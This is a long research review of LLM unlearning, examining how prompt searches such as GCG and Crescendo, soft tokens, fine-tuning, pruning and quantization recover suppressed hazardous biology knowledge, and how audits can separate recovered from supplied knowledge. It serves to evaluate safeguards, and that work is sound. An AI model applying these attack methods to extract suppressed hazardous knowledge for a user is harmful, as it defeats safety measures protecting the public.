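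The 89% is weaker evidence than it looks because the procedure centred the columns but did not rescale them, so attacks with large gains dominate. An attack whose gains vary ten times as widely as another's contributes a hundred times as much variance. Prompts recovered little from most of these models and fine-tuning recovered a lot, so three components could miss much of what distinguishes the prompt attacks and still explain most of the variance.

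The analysis also covers only the attacks in the matrix. Suppose someone invents an attack D that gains 40, 10, 10 and 40 points on the four made-up models. Its gains have zero correlation with those of A, B and C, so the earlier results don't predict them.

### Attacks that rise and fall together

Che and colleagues then grouped the attacks by how closely their gains were correlated, joining the most similar ones first. Attacks that work in similar ways mostly ended up together. The five prompt attacks had pairwise correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, so an auditor who runs all five and finds nothing learns little more than they would from running one.

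Tampering attacks were less alike. Fine-tuning all the weights gave quite different results from fine-tuning small adapters, even though both used biology papers. Pruning, benign fine-tuning, and perturbing the model's input vectors or activations tended to succeed on the same models as the prompt attacks that do not use gradients.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear because the points are not independent. Eight checkpoints came from each method's training run, and Che and colleagues note this and use the p-values only as a rough guide. Eight methods applied to one base model are closer to eight independent observations than to 65.

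The other reason is that a model can regain only about as much as it lost. Suppose attack X always recovers 10% of the lost accuracy and attack Y always recovers 90%. On an early checkpoint that has lost 5 points, they gain 0.5 and 4.5 points. On a late checkpoint that has lost 40, they gain 4 and 36. Their gains correlate perfectly, but the correlation reflects only how far unlearning had progressed. Weighting by the unlearning score reduces the influence of early checkpoints but doesn't remove this effect. A better test would correlate the share of lost accuracy each attack recovers.

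### Fine-tuning as an upper estimate

An attack can be informative about others without being correlated with them. Suppose the best prompts gain 2, 8 and 14 points on three models. If pruning gains 1, 4 and 7 points, an auditor can use it to rank the models by their vulnerability to prompts, but it understates the gain from prompts every time. If fine-tuning gains 45, 30 and 40 points, it ranks the model most resistant to prompts as the most vulnerable, but it never understates the gain from prompts.

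Che and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompt attacks on 65 models. On 64 of them, the better of adapter and full fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, provided a harder test with its own private prompt attack, which only the authors who worked there could access. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were also weaker, although the success of pruning and benign fine-tuning still correlated with that of the private attack. The five exceptions show that fine-tuning gives an estimate of how well other attacks will do, not a mathematical bound, and they could all have come from one unlearning method.

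The estimate is also very loose. For most of the fluent models, the fine-tuning result implied only that nearly all the lost knowledge might come back. An auditor could reach almost the same conclusion without an experiment by assuming that the original accuracy will return.

The size of the gain from fine-tuning only weakly predicts how well prompts will work. In the published accuracies for each method's best checkpoint, the gains from the best prompt attack and the best tampering attack have a correlation of 0.41. Without ELM, the correlation is 0.07.

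Che and colleagues repeated the analysis on nine versions of the same Llama model, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again beat the best of the five prompt attacks on every version except one, which had been trained to comply with everything. But it did not generally beat Cascade, a private attack by Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. Fine-tuning results may therefore underestimate what an attacker can do in a longer conversation.

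### Forecasting the worst prompt attack

Fine-tuning results might still improve a forecast that also uses prompt results. To test this, Che and colleagues fitted linear regressions that predicted the success of the most effective prompt attack on each model from the results of a few other attacks. They tested each regression on an unlearning method left out of its training data. They also left one of the six prompt attacks (counting the private one) out of the inputs at a time. With four attacks as inputs, adding tampering results raised the fit from r = 0.77 to r = 0.83.

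If r is an ordinary correlation, the share of variation explained (R²) rose from 59% to 69%. In their appendix, Che and colleagues measure the same comparison by R² and report a gain of 0.05 to 0.1. Part of this gain comes from how the comparison is set up. With one prompt attack left out, there are five ways to choose four inputs from the remaining prompt attacks, and 330 once the six tampering attacks are included. Che and colleagues report the best choice from each pool. The larger pool contains all five choices from the smaller one, so its best fit cannot be lower, and with so many options some will fit well by luck.

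The five most accurate sets of three attacks also all include at least one tampering attack. This is weak evidence too, because 200 of the 220 possible sets include one. Five sets picked at random would all include one about 62% of the time.

Che and colleagues think their experiment understates the value of tampering because two of the most effective prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, are very similar. The two have a correlation of 0.88, so either one predicts the other well, but a new attack might resemble neither. However, when Che and colleagues predicted the average prompt attack instead of the strongest, tampering results did not help.

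Che and colleagues then changed the questions instead of the attack. The models' scores on the UK AI Security Institute's own test of dangerous biology knowledge had a correlation of 0.64 with their WMDP scores. After allowing for that correlation, WMDP gains under tampering predicted little of the remaining variation in scores on the institute's test, except when the tampering was pruning or benign fine-tuning. An auditor who finds knowledge of one subject well suppressed should therefore not assume the same of another subject, or even of another test of the same subject.

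### Jailbreaks and relearning

Fan and colleagues reported in October 2025 that, across their twelve methods, resistance to jailbreaks correlated more closely with resistance to relearning on forget data than with resistance to fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. They suggest this is because jailbreaks and relearning are both worst-case attacks that use material from the forgotten subject, whereas unrelated fine-tuning is not.

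This seems to conflict with Che and colleagues, who found that benign fine-tuning behaved more like prompt attacks than fine-tuning on biology did. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Che and colleagues' benign text was also their retain set, while Fan and colleagues used tasks unrelated to their retain set. Fan and colleagues also used only one jailbreak method, which was guided by gradients, whereas the prompt attacks that most resembled benign fine-tuning in Che and colleagues' study did not use gradients.

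Another difference is that Fan and colleagues compared accuracy after each attack, whereas Che and colleagues compared gains. After any attack, a model that had forgotten little will score high and one that can no longer answer questions will score low. Both kinds of model raise the correlation even if jailbreaks and relearning exploit different weaknesses. Several of the twelve models gave no correct answers in their own words, so they probably contributed to the correlation.

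The check on Qwen2.5-14B did not include jailbreaks, but it shows that the result of one attack on the weights may not predict the result of another. Quantization recovered no WMDP accuracy from either the NPO or the RMU model, so an auditor who had tried only quantization would have passed both, although relearning restored most of the lost accuracy in each.

### Tests on other models in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Che and colleagues' prediction test on a different base model. The closest work compares prompt attacks with one another. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) applied five unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B, then attacked the models with an enhanced version of GCG and two attacks that need no access to the weights. One of those two, Crescendo, works over several turns of conversation. OrthoGrad, the only unlearning method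 the paper introduces, removes the part of each forgetting step that would conflict with the retain set. The table shows percent accuracy on the WMDP biology questions.

| Method | Llama, no attack | Llama, enhanced GCG | Llama, Crescendo | Zephyr, no attack | Zephyr, enhanced GCG | Zephyr, Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.1 | – | – | 65.9 | – | – |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 24.8 | 31.7 | 36.4 | 26.1 |
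| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 25.0 | 26.6 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 25.3 | 25.3 | 51.7 | 24.7 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 24.7 | 45.6 | 41.4 | 33.5 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 24.7 | 30.7 | 47.4 | 29.6 |

On Llama, Crescendo left every model at chance, including two that GCG had restored to about 60%. On Zephyr, NPO was the most vulnerable method to GCG and the least vulnerable to Crescendo, while ELM was vulnerable to both. The strong correlations among Che and colleagues' prompt attacks evidently do not extend to every prompt attack, so the failure of a conversation-based attack like Crescendo is poor evidence that a gradient-guided search like GCG would fail.

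These results also reverse part of Fan and colleagues' ranking, in which methods that lower output probabilities resisted jailbreaks better than RMU. Damage to the Llama RMU model explains some of the difference. Its MMLU score had fallen from 60% to 40%, and it answered only 26 of 100 harmless biology questions, while the original model answered all 100.

The strength of the search also matters, so two teams can run nominally the same attack on the same model and reach different conclusions. Diamant and colleagues took their version of GCG from Łucki and colleagues and ran it on the same public RMU version of Zephyr, but reached 36%, where Łucki and colleagues had reached 54% in 2024.

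The choice of text also matters for fine-tuning. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found on TOFU that training on forget and retain text together recovered the most knowledge. Its own method, FRP, resisted that attack best in every version of the test, but the ranking of methods was less stable when the attacker used only one kind of text. An auditor who tries only forget text could therefore misidentify the most robust method.

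Work on refusals gives further reason not to generalise from one base model. Hossain found that instruction training seemed to change resistance to tampering in opposite directions in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Under at least one attack, each of the 21 models in that study scored above 0.74 on a 0-to-1 scale of harmful compliance. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, one attack on the activations worked far more often on a small Gemma model defended with TAR than on a Llama model with the same defence.

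### What an auditor can conclude

If brief fine-tuning on text that does not contain the answers restores the knowledge, unlearning did not remove it. Anyone who can download the weights, or fine-tune the model through a company's service, should be able to recover it. Ordinary users may not, because prompts can recover almost nothing, as with RR. How much prompts recover depends on the unlearning method and on how well the attacker searches for effective prompts.

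If fine-tuning fails to recover the unlearned knowledge, that is weak evidence that prompts would fail too, since fine-tuning rarely did worse than prompts in Che and colleagues' tests of unlearning. This evidence covers only single prompts on one Llama model, and Cascade's success against refusal training suggests that it may not extend to long conversations. It also means little unless the auditor has varied the learning rate and the training text, as Qi and colleagues did with TAR, and has checked that the model can still answer harmless questions on related subjects.

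An auditor with time for only three or four attacks learns more from attacks that work differently than from several prompt searches. A reasonable set would be a gradient-guided prompt search, fine-tuning on related text at several learning rates, and perturbing the activations. If the model is available only through an interface, the auditor should add a multi-turn conversation attack or use it in place of one of these.

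## Do the attacks recover knowledge or supply it?

Every attack uses something from outside the unlearned model, such as training text, a list of target answers or a copy of the original model. If the attacked model then answers correctly, the answer may have come from its weights or from what the attacker supplied. This objection applies to most of the evidence for suppression, because most of that evidence comes from successful attacks.

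Deeb and Roger's definition of removal allows an exact statement of the objection. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, U(θ) the unlearned weights and d everything the attacker brings. By the chain rule for mutual information,

$$I(U(\theta), d;\,Y) = I(d;\,Y) + I(U(\theta);\,Y\,|\,d)$$

The left side is what the weights and the attacker's material together reveal about the answer, and a successful attack shows that this total is large. The first term on the right is what the material reveals by itself, and the second is what the weights add. An attack is evidence of surviving knowledge only to the extent that the first term is small. For example, if an attacker types "The World Health Organization dates from 1948" and then asks for the year, the model can answer correctly even if its weights contain no information about the organization.

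### Eliciting text the model never saw

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, examined an attack that can supply the whole answer itself. A language model converts each token into a vector, made up of 4,096 numbers in the models they used. A soft token is a vector that the attacker tunes directly, so it usually matches no real word. They appended soft tokens to each question and adjusted them for up to 3,000 steps until the model produced the target answer. If that failed, they doubled the number of soft tokens, up to 16. A model that has forgotten the answers should need more soft tokens than one that still has them.

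They used seven methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and refusal training, to make Llama 2 and Llama 3 models forget a tenth of TOFU's invented authors. As controls, they attacked a version that had learned all the authors and one that had never trained on TOFU. The table gives the average number of soft tokens needed per answer.

| Model | Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | Llama 3 (8 billion weights) |
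|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU, no unlearning | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Seven unlearned versions | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

No difference between any two models was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.509. When the search ran for 10,000 steps, one or two soft tokens were enough to produce every answer. Llama 2 is the cleaner control because Meta released it before TOFU existed. It could not have known the biographies of TOFU's invented people, so the attack must have supplied them.

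Chen and colleagues then used soft tokens to make the model write strings of random characters, which no training text would contain. One soft token could produce 150 characters, and ten could produce over 400. This is unsurprising because a soft token can hold far more information than such a string contains. A random choice among 94 characters carries about 6.6 bits, so 150 characters carry just under 1,000 bits. A soft token of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has room for about 65,000.

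The result discredits any audit that tunes a separate set of vectors for each answer. It also weakens the finding in *Soft Prompt Threats* that altered input vectors made the Harry Potter model name Ron and Hermione again, except where the same vectors work on questions they were not tuned for. The result does not show that unlearning worked. In the same study, the Harry Potter model revealed all the unlearned information when Chen and colleagues put their questions in a conversation format and reworded them by hand, without tuning them towards a target.

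### The case that evaluations are inconclusive

Soft tokens are an extreme case, but in June 2025 Feng and colleagues extended the objection to ordinary text prompts and fine-tuning. Their prompt experiments concern the adapted search that Łucki and colleagues used to raise the RMU model's accuracy on WMDP biology to 53.9%. The search found a string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, which can carry 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. Each four-option answer takes two bits to specify, and Feng and colleagues estimate that 55% of the roughly 1,300 answers come to 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle hold that many answers.

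Their estimate is generous to the defender of the attack. Since guessing already gets a quarter right, the most efficient code that achieves accuracy p needs only

$$2 - H(p) - (1-p)\log_2 3$$

bits per question, where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. At p = 0.55 this is about 0.29 bits, or some 380 bits for the whole test. But the size of a string limits only what it could contain. The search tuned this one on six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits, and compared the two models' activations on those questions alone. It had no access to the other answers, so it could hardly have encoded them.

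Feng and colleagues also tried to show injection directly. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised the answers, then used this copy to tune a prefix on seven questions. Putting this prefix before the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge of the forget set. Alternatively, the original model may have known more than its first score suggested, and the prefix may have helped it answer in the right format. Either way, a model that had unlearned nothing gained about 14 points from a prompt. NPO gained 16.5 points in Łucki and colleagues' test, so a gain of that size is weak evidence that an attack recovered knowledge until someone has run the same search on a suitable control.

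Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model that Microsoft released before TOFU existed. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of TOFU's 200 authors and trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although the questions were supposed to concern different people. TOFU evidently contains patterns that carry over from one author to another. Feng and colleagues do not identify these patterns, but a name can hint at a birthplace, and test writers often give away answers through their wording. A relearning attack that trains on retained TOFU questions could therefore raise accuracy on forgotten ones without recovering any knowledge.

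### Answers that depend on the format

Feng and colleagues also criticize how researchers measure knowledge. Two common ways to score a multiple-choice question are to take the letter (A, B, C or D) with the highest probability, or the option whose full text has the highest average probability per token. After fine-tuning, the unlearned models regained roughly their original accuracy when scored by letter. They did not recover in the same way when scored by text, and NPO models recovered least. The prompt search showed the same gap, with the RMU model reaching 53.9% by letter but only 26.3% when Feng and colleagues checked what it wrote.

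Recovery also depended on the format of the training text. Feng and colleagues took one model that had unlearned multiple-choice questions with NPO and another that had unlearned scientific papers with RMU, and fine-tuned each on retain data in both formats. Recovery generally took fewer examples when the formats of unlearning and relearning matched. So an attacker who doesn't know how the developer unlearned the model may need more data, and a model could pass an audit too easily if the audit uses the wrong format.

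A third experiment used the adversarial compression ratio, the length of a text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. A 10-token answer has a ratio of 2.5 if that prompt is 4 tokens long and 1.25 if it is 8. On WMDP biology, the median ratio was 2.50 for the original Zephyr model, 1.25 for the RMU version and 1.58 for the NPO version. On chemistry, which none of the models had unlearned, RMU left the median at 1.67. The ratio roughly limits how much of the answer the prompt can supply, because an answer longer than its prompt must come partly from the model. But the model may be contributing only its knowledge of English, so the measure still needs a reference model.

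The ranking of methods changed with the task. RMU and NPO reduced the success rate of the search only a little when the model had to choose among the four letters, but a lot when the correct letter had to rank above every other token in the vocabulary. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU reduced the success rate and NPO raised it above the original model's.

Feng and colleagues derive two principles from these results. *Minimal information injection* means a test should add as little information to the model as possible, and researchers should state an "injection budget" for each attack. *Downstream task awareness* means a test should cover the ways people will use the model, so researchers should report leakage across several formats. They also recommend memorisation tests as a strict standard. If a model still reproduces a training passage from a shorter prompt, unlearning has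 failed, but if it doesn't, the test can't show whether unlearning succeeded.

The second principle is less relevant to removal than the first. If a model picks the right letter far more often than chance, and the attack didn't supply the answers, then the weights contain information about those answers, even if the model can't write a sentence about them. A gap between multiple-choice and written answers matters to a developer who wants to know what an attacker could do with the model, but it doesn't support a claim that the knowledge is gone.

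### Four controls

Under a test that Łucki and colleagues proposed in 2024, unlearning fails if someone can recover significant accuracy either without changing the weights or by training on data that shares little or no information with the target. They reasoned that an attack that leaves the weights unchanged can reach only knowledge the model already had. The soft-token study shows that this is not always true, because an attack on the input can supply a whole answer. The first half of the test therefore needs a further condition, and researchers have used four controls that can provide it.

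The first way to tell whether an attack recovers knowledge or supplies it is to score the attack on facts that the attacker did not use. Deeb and Roger did this by retraining on some forgotten facts and testing on others, which keeps I(d; Y) small if the facts are independent. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) used the same design. It fine-tuned unlearned versions of a three-billion-weight Llama model on 10% or 30% of the forget set and found that much of the rest came back. But separate questions can still share patterns, as Feng and colleagues' Phi-1.5 result shows, and Deeb and Roger could rule out shared patterns only for their invented birthdays.

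Another control is to use one attack for every question, as Che and colleagues did with strings and perturbations tuned on 64 held-out questions. This control depends on how the attacker builds the attack, not on its size. Łucki and colleagues restored all the accuracy lost to RMU by removing one direction per layer. Each direction consists of thousands of numbers, more than enough to encode the test answers, but they computed it from the difference between two models' activations and never fitted it to the answers.

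Attackers can also train on text that is, to varying degrees, unrelated to the unlearned knowledge, such as Łucki and colleagues' ten general biology passages or the web pages in Doshi and Cooper Stickland's experiment. Rounding the weights to 4 bits requires no text at all. Feng and colleagues attribute RMU's rise to 62.4% to five retain-set samples, but the original paper gives that figure for five forget-set samples. Ten retain-set samples gave 61.6%, so the correction hardly changes the argument. However, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge in Dang and colleagues' models, although other attacks did.

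The most general control is to run the same attack on a reference model that never had the knowledge. This measures the first term in the formula instead of assuming that it is small. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned Llama 2 models on the TOFU forget set itself, which supplies the answers outright. The results are still informative because the paper includes a retrained model that had never seen the forget set. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or refusals relearned quickly. The paper's own method resisted relearning better, but not as well as the retrained model. *BLADE* (2026) also fine-tuned on the TOFU forget set, for one pass, and measured the drop in a combined score. On its own, that drop does not separate knowledge the attack recovered from knowledge it supplied.

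*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a framework for models that handle both images and text, combines two of the controls. It separates the attacker's data from the test data, and it compares the unlearned model with a reference trained only on retained data, giving both the same budget. If the unlearned model recovers faster than the reference, the paper treats this as evidence that information remained. It says final accuracy after unlimited retraining "is not sufficient evidence". With enough training, even the reference model would learn the subject.

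The table shows which controls the main studies met, counting the best-controlled attack in each.

| Study | Scored on answers the attacker did not use | One attack for all questions | Unrelated text, or none | Ignorant reference model attacked too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, quantization on MUSE | Yes | Yes | Yes, no text at all | Yes |
| Łucki and colleagues, WMDP | Yes | Yes | Partly, general biology | No |
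| Doshi and Cooper Stickland, fine-tuning on WMDP | Yes | Yes | Yes, web pages | No |
| Deeb and Roger | Yes | Yes | No, other forgotten facts | Only for invented birthdays |
| Che and colleagues, WMDP | Yes | Yes | Partly, Wikipedia text or general biology | No, only the original model |
| Lee and colleagues, distillation | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, soft tokens | No | No | No | Yes |

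Only quantization met all four controls. It recovered much more of the news articles than a reference model could produce, but its margin on questions about the Harry Potter books was small. The MUSE models had also learned those texts by fine-tuning, and facts learned that way can behave differently under unlearning. For hazardous knowledge from the original training, no study in the table attacked a comparable model that lacked it. The evidence that attacks recover this knowledge rather than supply it therefore rests on the other three controls. It is still strong, because a handful of general biology passages could hardly have taught the answers.

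*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimates how much knowledge remains in a model's internal representations and compares this estimate with the success of two attacks. The correlation was strong and positive across several families of models with up to seven billion weights. If the attacks had mostly supplied the answers, their success should not have depended much on what the representations held. But a third factor, such as how strongly unlearning was applied to each model, could produce some of the correlation.

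### A worked example

Suppose an attack raises an unlearned model's accuracy on a four-option test from 30% to 60%. The same attack raises the accuracy of a reference model that never saw the material from 30% to 45%. The original model scores 70% with or without the attack.

| Model | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 70% |
| Unlearned | 30% | 60% |
| Reference | 30% | 45% |

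The unlearned model gained 30 points. The reference model, which had no knowledge to recover, gained 15, so the attack can add that much through new facts, test-taking habits or answer options that are easy to guess. The other 15 points are evidence of knowledge that survived unlearning. Without the reference model, an auditor would have counted all 30 points as recovered and reported a recovered share of 30/40, or 75%.

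The recovered share also needs correcting, because the original model's lead over the reference is smaller after the attack:

$$\text{corrected share} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{reference}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{reference}}} = \frac{60-45}{70-45} = 60\%$$

with all three accuracies measured after the attack. In this example, half of the gain turns out to be spurious, but the unlearned model has still regained 60% of the advantage that the original has over a model without the knowledge. If the reference had also reached 60%, the share would be zero and the attack would show nothing.

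Sampling error and imperfect reference models both limit the precision of such a figure. Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty of an accuracy based on 314 questions at about 5.5 percentage points either way, so the difference between two such accuracies has a margin of nearly 8 points. A 15-point difference would be larger than that margin, unlike a 5-point one. A reference model also rarely differs from the unlearned one only in the forgotten facts. If it lacks neighbouring knowledge too, it may learn more slowly, and the comparison will overstate how much knowledge survived. If unlearning has damaged the unlearned model, the comparison can understate it.

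### Other limits of the evidence

Most of these experiments used models with seven or eight billion weights. Che and colleagues tested only versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and acknowledge that other models may behave differently. Chen and colleagues expect soft tokens to be just as powerful on larger models, but that doesn't mean unlearning will be equally effective on them. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) tested models as large as Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion weights, but skipped two of their four test sets on it because the computation exceeded their budget. Their main measure tracks how unlearning changes the model's sensitivity to its weights, which does not establish whether an attacker could recover the knowledge. They found that the same method could leave quite different traces in different models, which is a reason not to generalize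 from a single model.

Most of the scores also come from multiple-choice questions, which can mismeasure a model's knowledge. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) used questions that take several steps of reasoning and found that existing methods still had difficulty combining forgetting, robustness and general ability. It covers only factual knowledge, mainly in English.

The methods under attack may also be weaker than they need to be. Unlearning depends heavily on its settings, and researchers who propose a new method or attack have less reason to tune the older methods carefully. On WMDP, Ataee and Triantafillou classed three of their twelve methods as having changed almost no part of Llama-3.1-8B. It is unclear whether the settings or the methods were responsible. An attack on such a model would show little about the method, because there would be hardly any unlearning to undo. Xiao and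 colleagues avoided part of the problem by saving their models after every pass through the data and attacking every saved version. They then compared models with nearly the same accuracy on the forget set and a similar loss on general text, and the models trained with their method were still more robust than those trained without it.

Finally, most of the successful attacks, including Łucki and colleagues' attacks on RMU, assume more access than an ordinary user has. A soft token requires access to the model's input vectors, and tuning it requires the target text, so the attack would be of little use to someone who wants to learn that text. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* tests only open-weight models because its recovery methods change the weights. The experiments therefore bear more directly on models that anyone can download, and on claims that the information has left the weights, than on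 how much a person could extract through a chat window.

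## From removing knowledge to raising the attacker's cost

As successful attacks accumulated, many researchers shifted from asking whether a method removed the knowledge toward asking how much work an attacker must do to recover it. Their tests have changed more than the way they describe their results, and some papers from 2026 still claim removal based on ordinary benchmark scores.

### How the wording changed

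Eldan and Russinovich reported in 2023 that they had "effectively" erased a model's knowledge of Harry Potter, and the WMDP team's safety case of early 2024 depended on unlearning having removed the hazardous knowledge.

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024), to which 75 experts contributed, gave a more guarded official assessment. Its section "Removing hazardous capabilities" says that unlearning can help to remove certain capabilities, but that the methods "can often fail to perform unlearning robustly". It adds that unlearning should ideally hold up against extraction attacks, unfamiliar situations such as foreign languages, and "small amounts of fine-tuning". The last condition already judges unlearning partly by how large an attack it withstands.

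That December, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), a group of computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, went further in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. They pointed out that the field used "unlearning" for both removal and suppression, and that most unlearning methods for generative AI aim at suppression. They wrote that such methods arguably have "nothing to do with" unlearning and look more like alignment training, which teaches a model how to behave. As an example of overclaiming, they quoted the interim report's sentence that unlearning can help to remove capabilities. That was a little unfair, since the report gives its caveat about robustness a few lines later.

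They also argued that real removal would often fail to achieve what people want. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, but it can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because he appears in some of the personal photographs among them. The same problem arises in safety. A student can derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a high school chemistry course, and deleting the whole course would remove far too much.

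In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (January 2025), Barez, Fu and colleagues still defined forgetting strictly, as the updated system no longer "exhibit[ing] or retain[ing]" the knowledge, but judged that existing methods "typically mask rather than eliminate capabilities". Their list of tests includes whether the lost knowledge is hard to relearn, and they noted that earlier work on image models had used the time or difficulty of relearning to gauge how deep the unlearning went. They also doubted that removing facts would remove abilities, because a model might rebuild a security exploit from basic programming concepts it was allowed to keep.

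Papers from 2026 differ in how strongly they claim to remove knowledge. Fang and colleagues claim "near-complete removal" for their method, KUDA, based on its scores on WMDP and MUSE. KUDA turns activations away from their original direction. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe requests to remove people or brands from a model, but their defence keeps them "suppressed". *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) calls durable removal of hazardous knowledge a safety-critical requirement but does not present its own method as a complete solution. It also reports that earlier methods fail when the weights are compressed to 4 bits. That claim is firmer than the evidence, because Fan and colleagues found that rounding barely changed the WMDP results of the methods they tested.

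The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of forgetting: suppressing the behaviour, weakening the internal representation, and true forgetting, where the model is equivalent to one retrained without the data. It reviews gradient ascent and related methods, methods that estimate the influence of individual training examples, and methods that edit only selected weights. None of them achieved true forgetting.

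Policy documents still describe unlearning as both suppression and removal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the successor to the interim report, describes unlearning algorithms as "meant to actively suppress harmful capabilities" and, in the next sentence, as a targeted way of "removing" them. It adds that current algorithms are not always robust and can affect other capabilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, recommends investing in unlearning because it could "selectively erase" dangerous knowledge, though it calls such approaches early-stage.

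These documents discuss what unlearning might do more than who uses it. The 2026 safety report notes that AI developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, so outsiders can't easily tell how much any company relies on unlearning. The report recommends layering safeguards, such as combining a safety-trained model with input and output filters and monitoring. A developer can use unlearning as one of these layers without claiming that it removed any knowledge.

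### Measuring the cost of recovery

Two measures have largely taken the place of a yes-or-no verdict on removal. One is the model's accuracy after the strongest attack that the researchers tried. The other is the number of steps, examples or hours that an attacker needs to reach a chosen accuracy. Both come from the same curve. Let A(b) be the highest accuracy that any known attack a reaches on the model θ with a budget of at most b:

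$$A(b) = \max_{a:\ \text{cost}(a)\le b}\ \text{Accuracy}(a(\theta))$$

The first measure reads the height of this curve at a fixed budget. The second finds the smallest budget at which the curve reaches a target τ:

$$C(\tau) = \min\{b : A(b)\ge \tau\}$$

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* uses the first measure, taking the maximum over several relearning attacks. It notes that recent studies treat resistance to fine-tuning as the main criterion of robust unlearning.

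Since enough fine-tuning will teach the subject to any capable model, the cost needs dividing by the cost for a reference model:

$$\text{relative cost} = \frac{C_{\text{unlearned}}(\tau)}{C_{\text{reference}}(\tau)}$$

A ratio near 1 means the unlearned model has no useful head start, and a ratio near 0 means it has kept most of the knowledge.

Suppose a model scored 70% on a hazardous-knowledge test before unlearning and 28% after it. An attacker wants to raise the score back to 65% and can rent a processor for $2 an hour. The figures in this example are invented.

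| Model | Fine-tuning needed to reach 65% | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 2 hours | $4 |
| Reference | 200 hours | $400 |

A developer could truthfully advertise that attackers now need two hours of computation to recover the knowledge, where they previously needed none. But teaching the model the subject from scratch would take 200 hours, so the attacker needs only 1% of that computation. A better method that raised the recovery time to 50 hours would increase this share to 25%.

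If the reference model needed only three hours, even perfect removal would cost the attacker no more than $6. By contrast, one training run for a large model can cost the defender up to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Diamant and colleagues.

Published claims usually measure an attacker's effort in tokens, examples or steps instead of hours. Steps are hard to compare between studies because batch sizes vary. Five hundred steps use 2,000 texts with four in each batch, but 32,000 with 64 in each batch. Tokens are easier to compare. The largest model that Glarou and Jaggi trained with DETER needs more than 20 times as many tokens to learn to predict medical papers as a model that never saw the subject because its training data was filtered.

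### Why removal does not fix the cost

If a model can be harder to teach than one that lacks the knowledge, then how much a model knows and how quickly it learns are separate properties. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues this in general. It gives cases in which one training step recovers the target even though the weights carry no information about it. It also shows that models with equal information can recover at different speeds, for instance because their training order differed or because different weights can compute the same function.

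A variant of the toy model with a gate and a stored fact illustrates the last point. Its output is again g × k, but the right answer y is now either +1 or −1, chosen by a coin toss independent of the model. One version has g = 1 and k = 0, and another has g = 0.01 and k = 0. Both output 0, and neither holds any information about the toss. An attacker who knows y takes one training step on the error ½(y − gk)² with a learning rate of 1, which adds g × y to k and leaves g unchanged. The first model's output becomes y and the second's becomes 0.0001y, a 10,000-fold difference between models that started with the same information about the answer.

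The attacker in this example had to supply y, which is easy for some knowledge. Anyone can find published virology papers, so even if a developer truly removed virology from a model, an attacker could teach it again, and the only protection would be the effort this takes. But an attacker who doesn't have a private telephone number cannot train the model on it, and if the weights hold no information about the number, the attacker can only guess it. Removing such information is therefore worth much more than delaying an attacker.

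*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) takes the idea of making attacks harder to its conclusion. It examines whether a released model can resist later learning a chosen capability from clean data that does not overlap with earlier material, while otherwise working normally. It hardly matters whether the model ever had that capability. "Unlearning" is a poor name for this goal, but the goal may suit open-weight models better than removing knowledge does.

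### When added cost is enough

Making extraction moderately difficult can be enough to protect a model behind an interface. An attacker must repeat the work for each new question, and the company can watch for repeated attempts, close accounts, filter answers and replace the model. If a hidden answer takes 500 prompts to extract and the company closes an account after 100 suspicious ones, each answer uses up five accounts. Shankar and colleagues consider suppression adequate against casual questioning through an interface but not against someone who searches systematically for prompts.

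The interface does not block every attack. Bogen and colleagues point out that users can put the missing information into the prompt and have the model reason about it, which would work even on a model that was never trained on the data. And if the company sells a fine-tuning service, its customers can do some of what an attacker with the weights could do.

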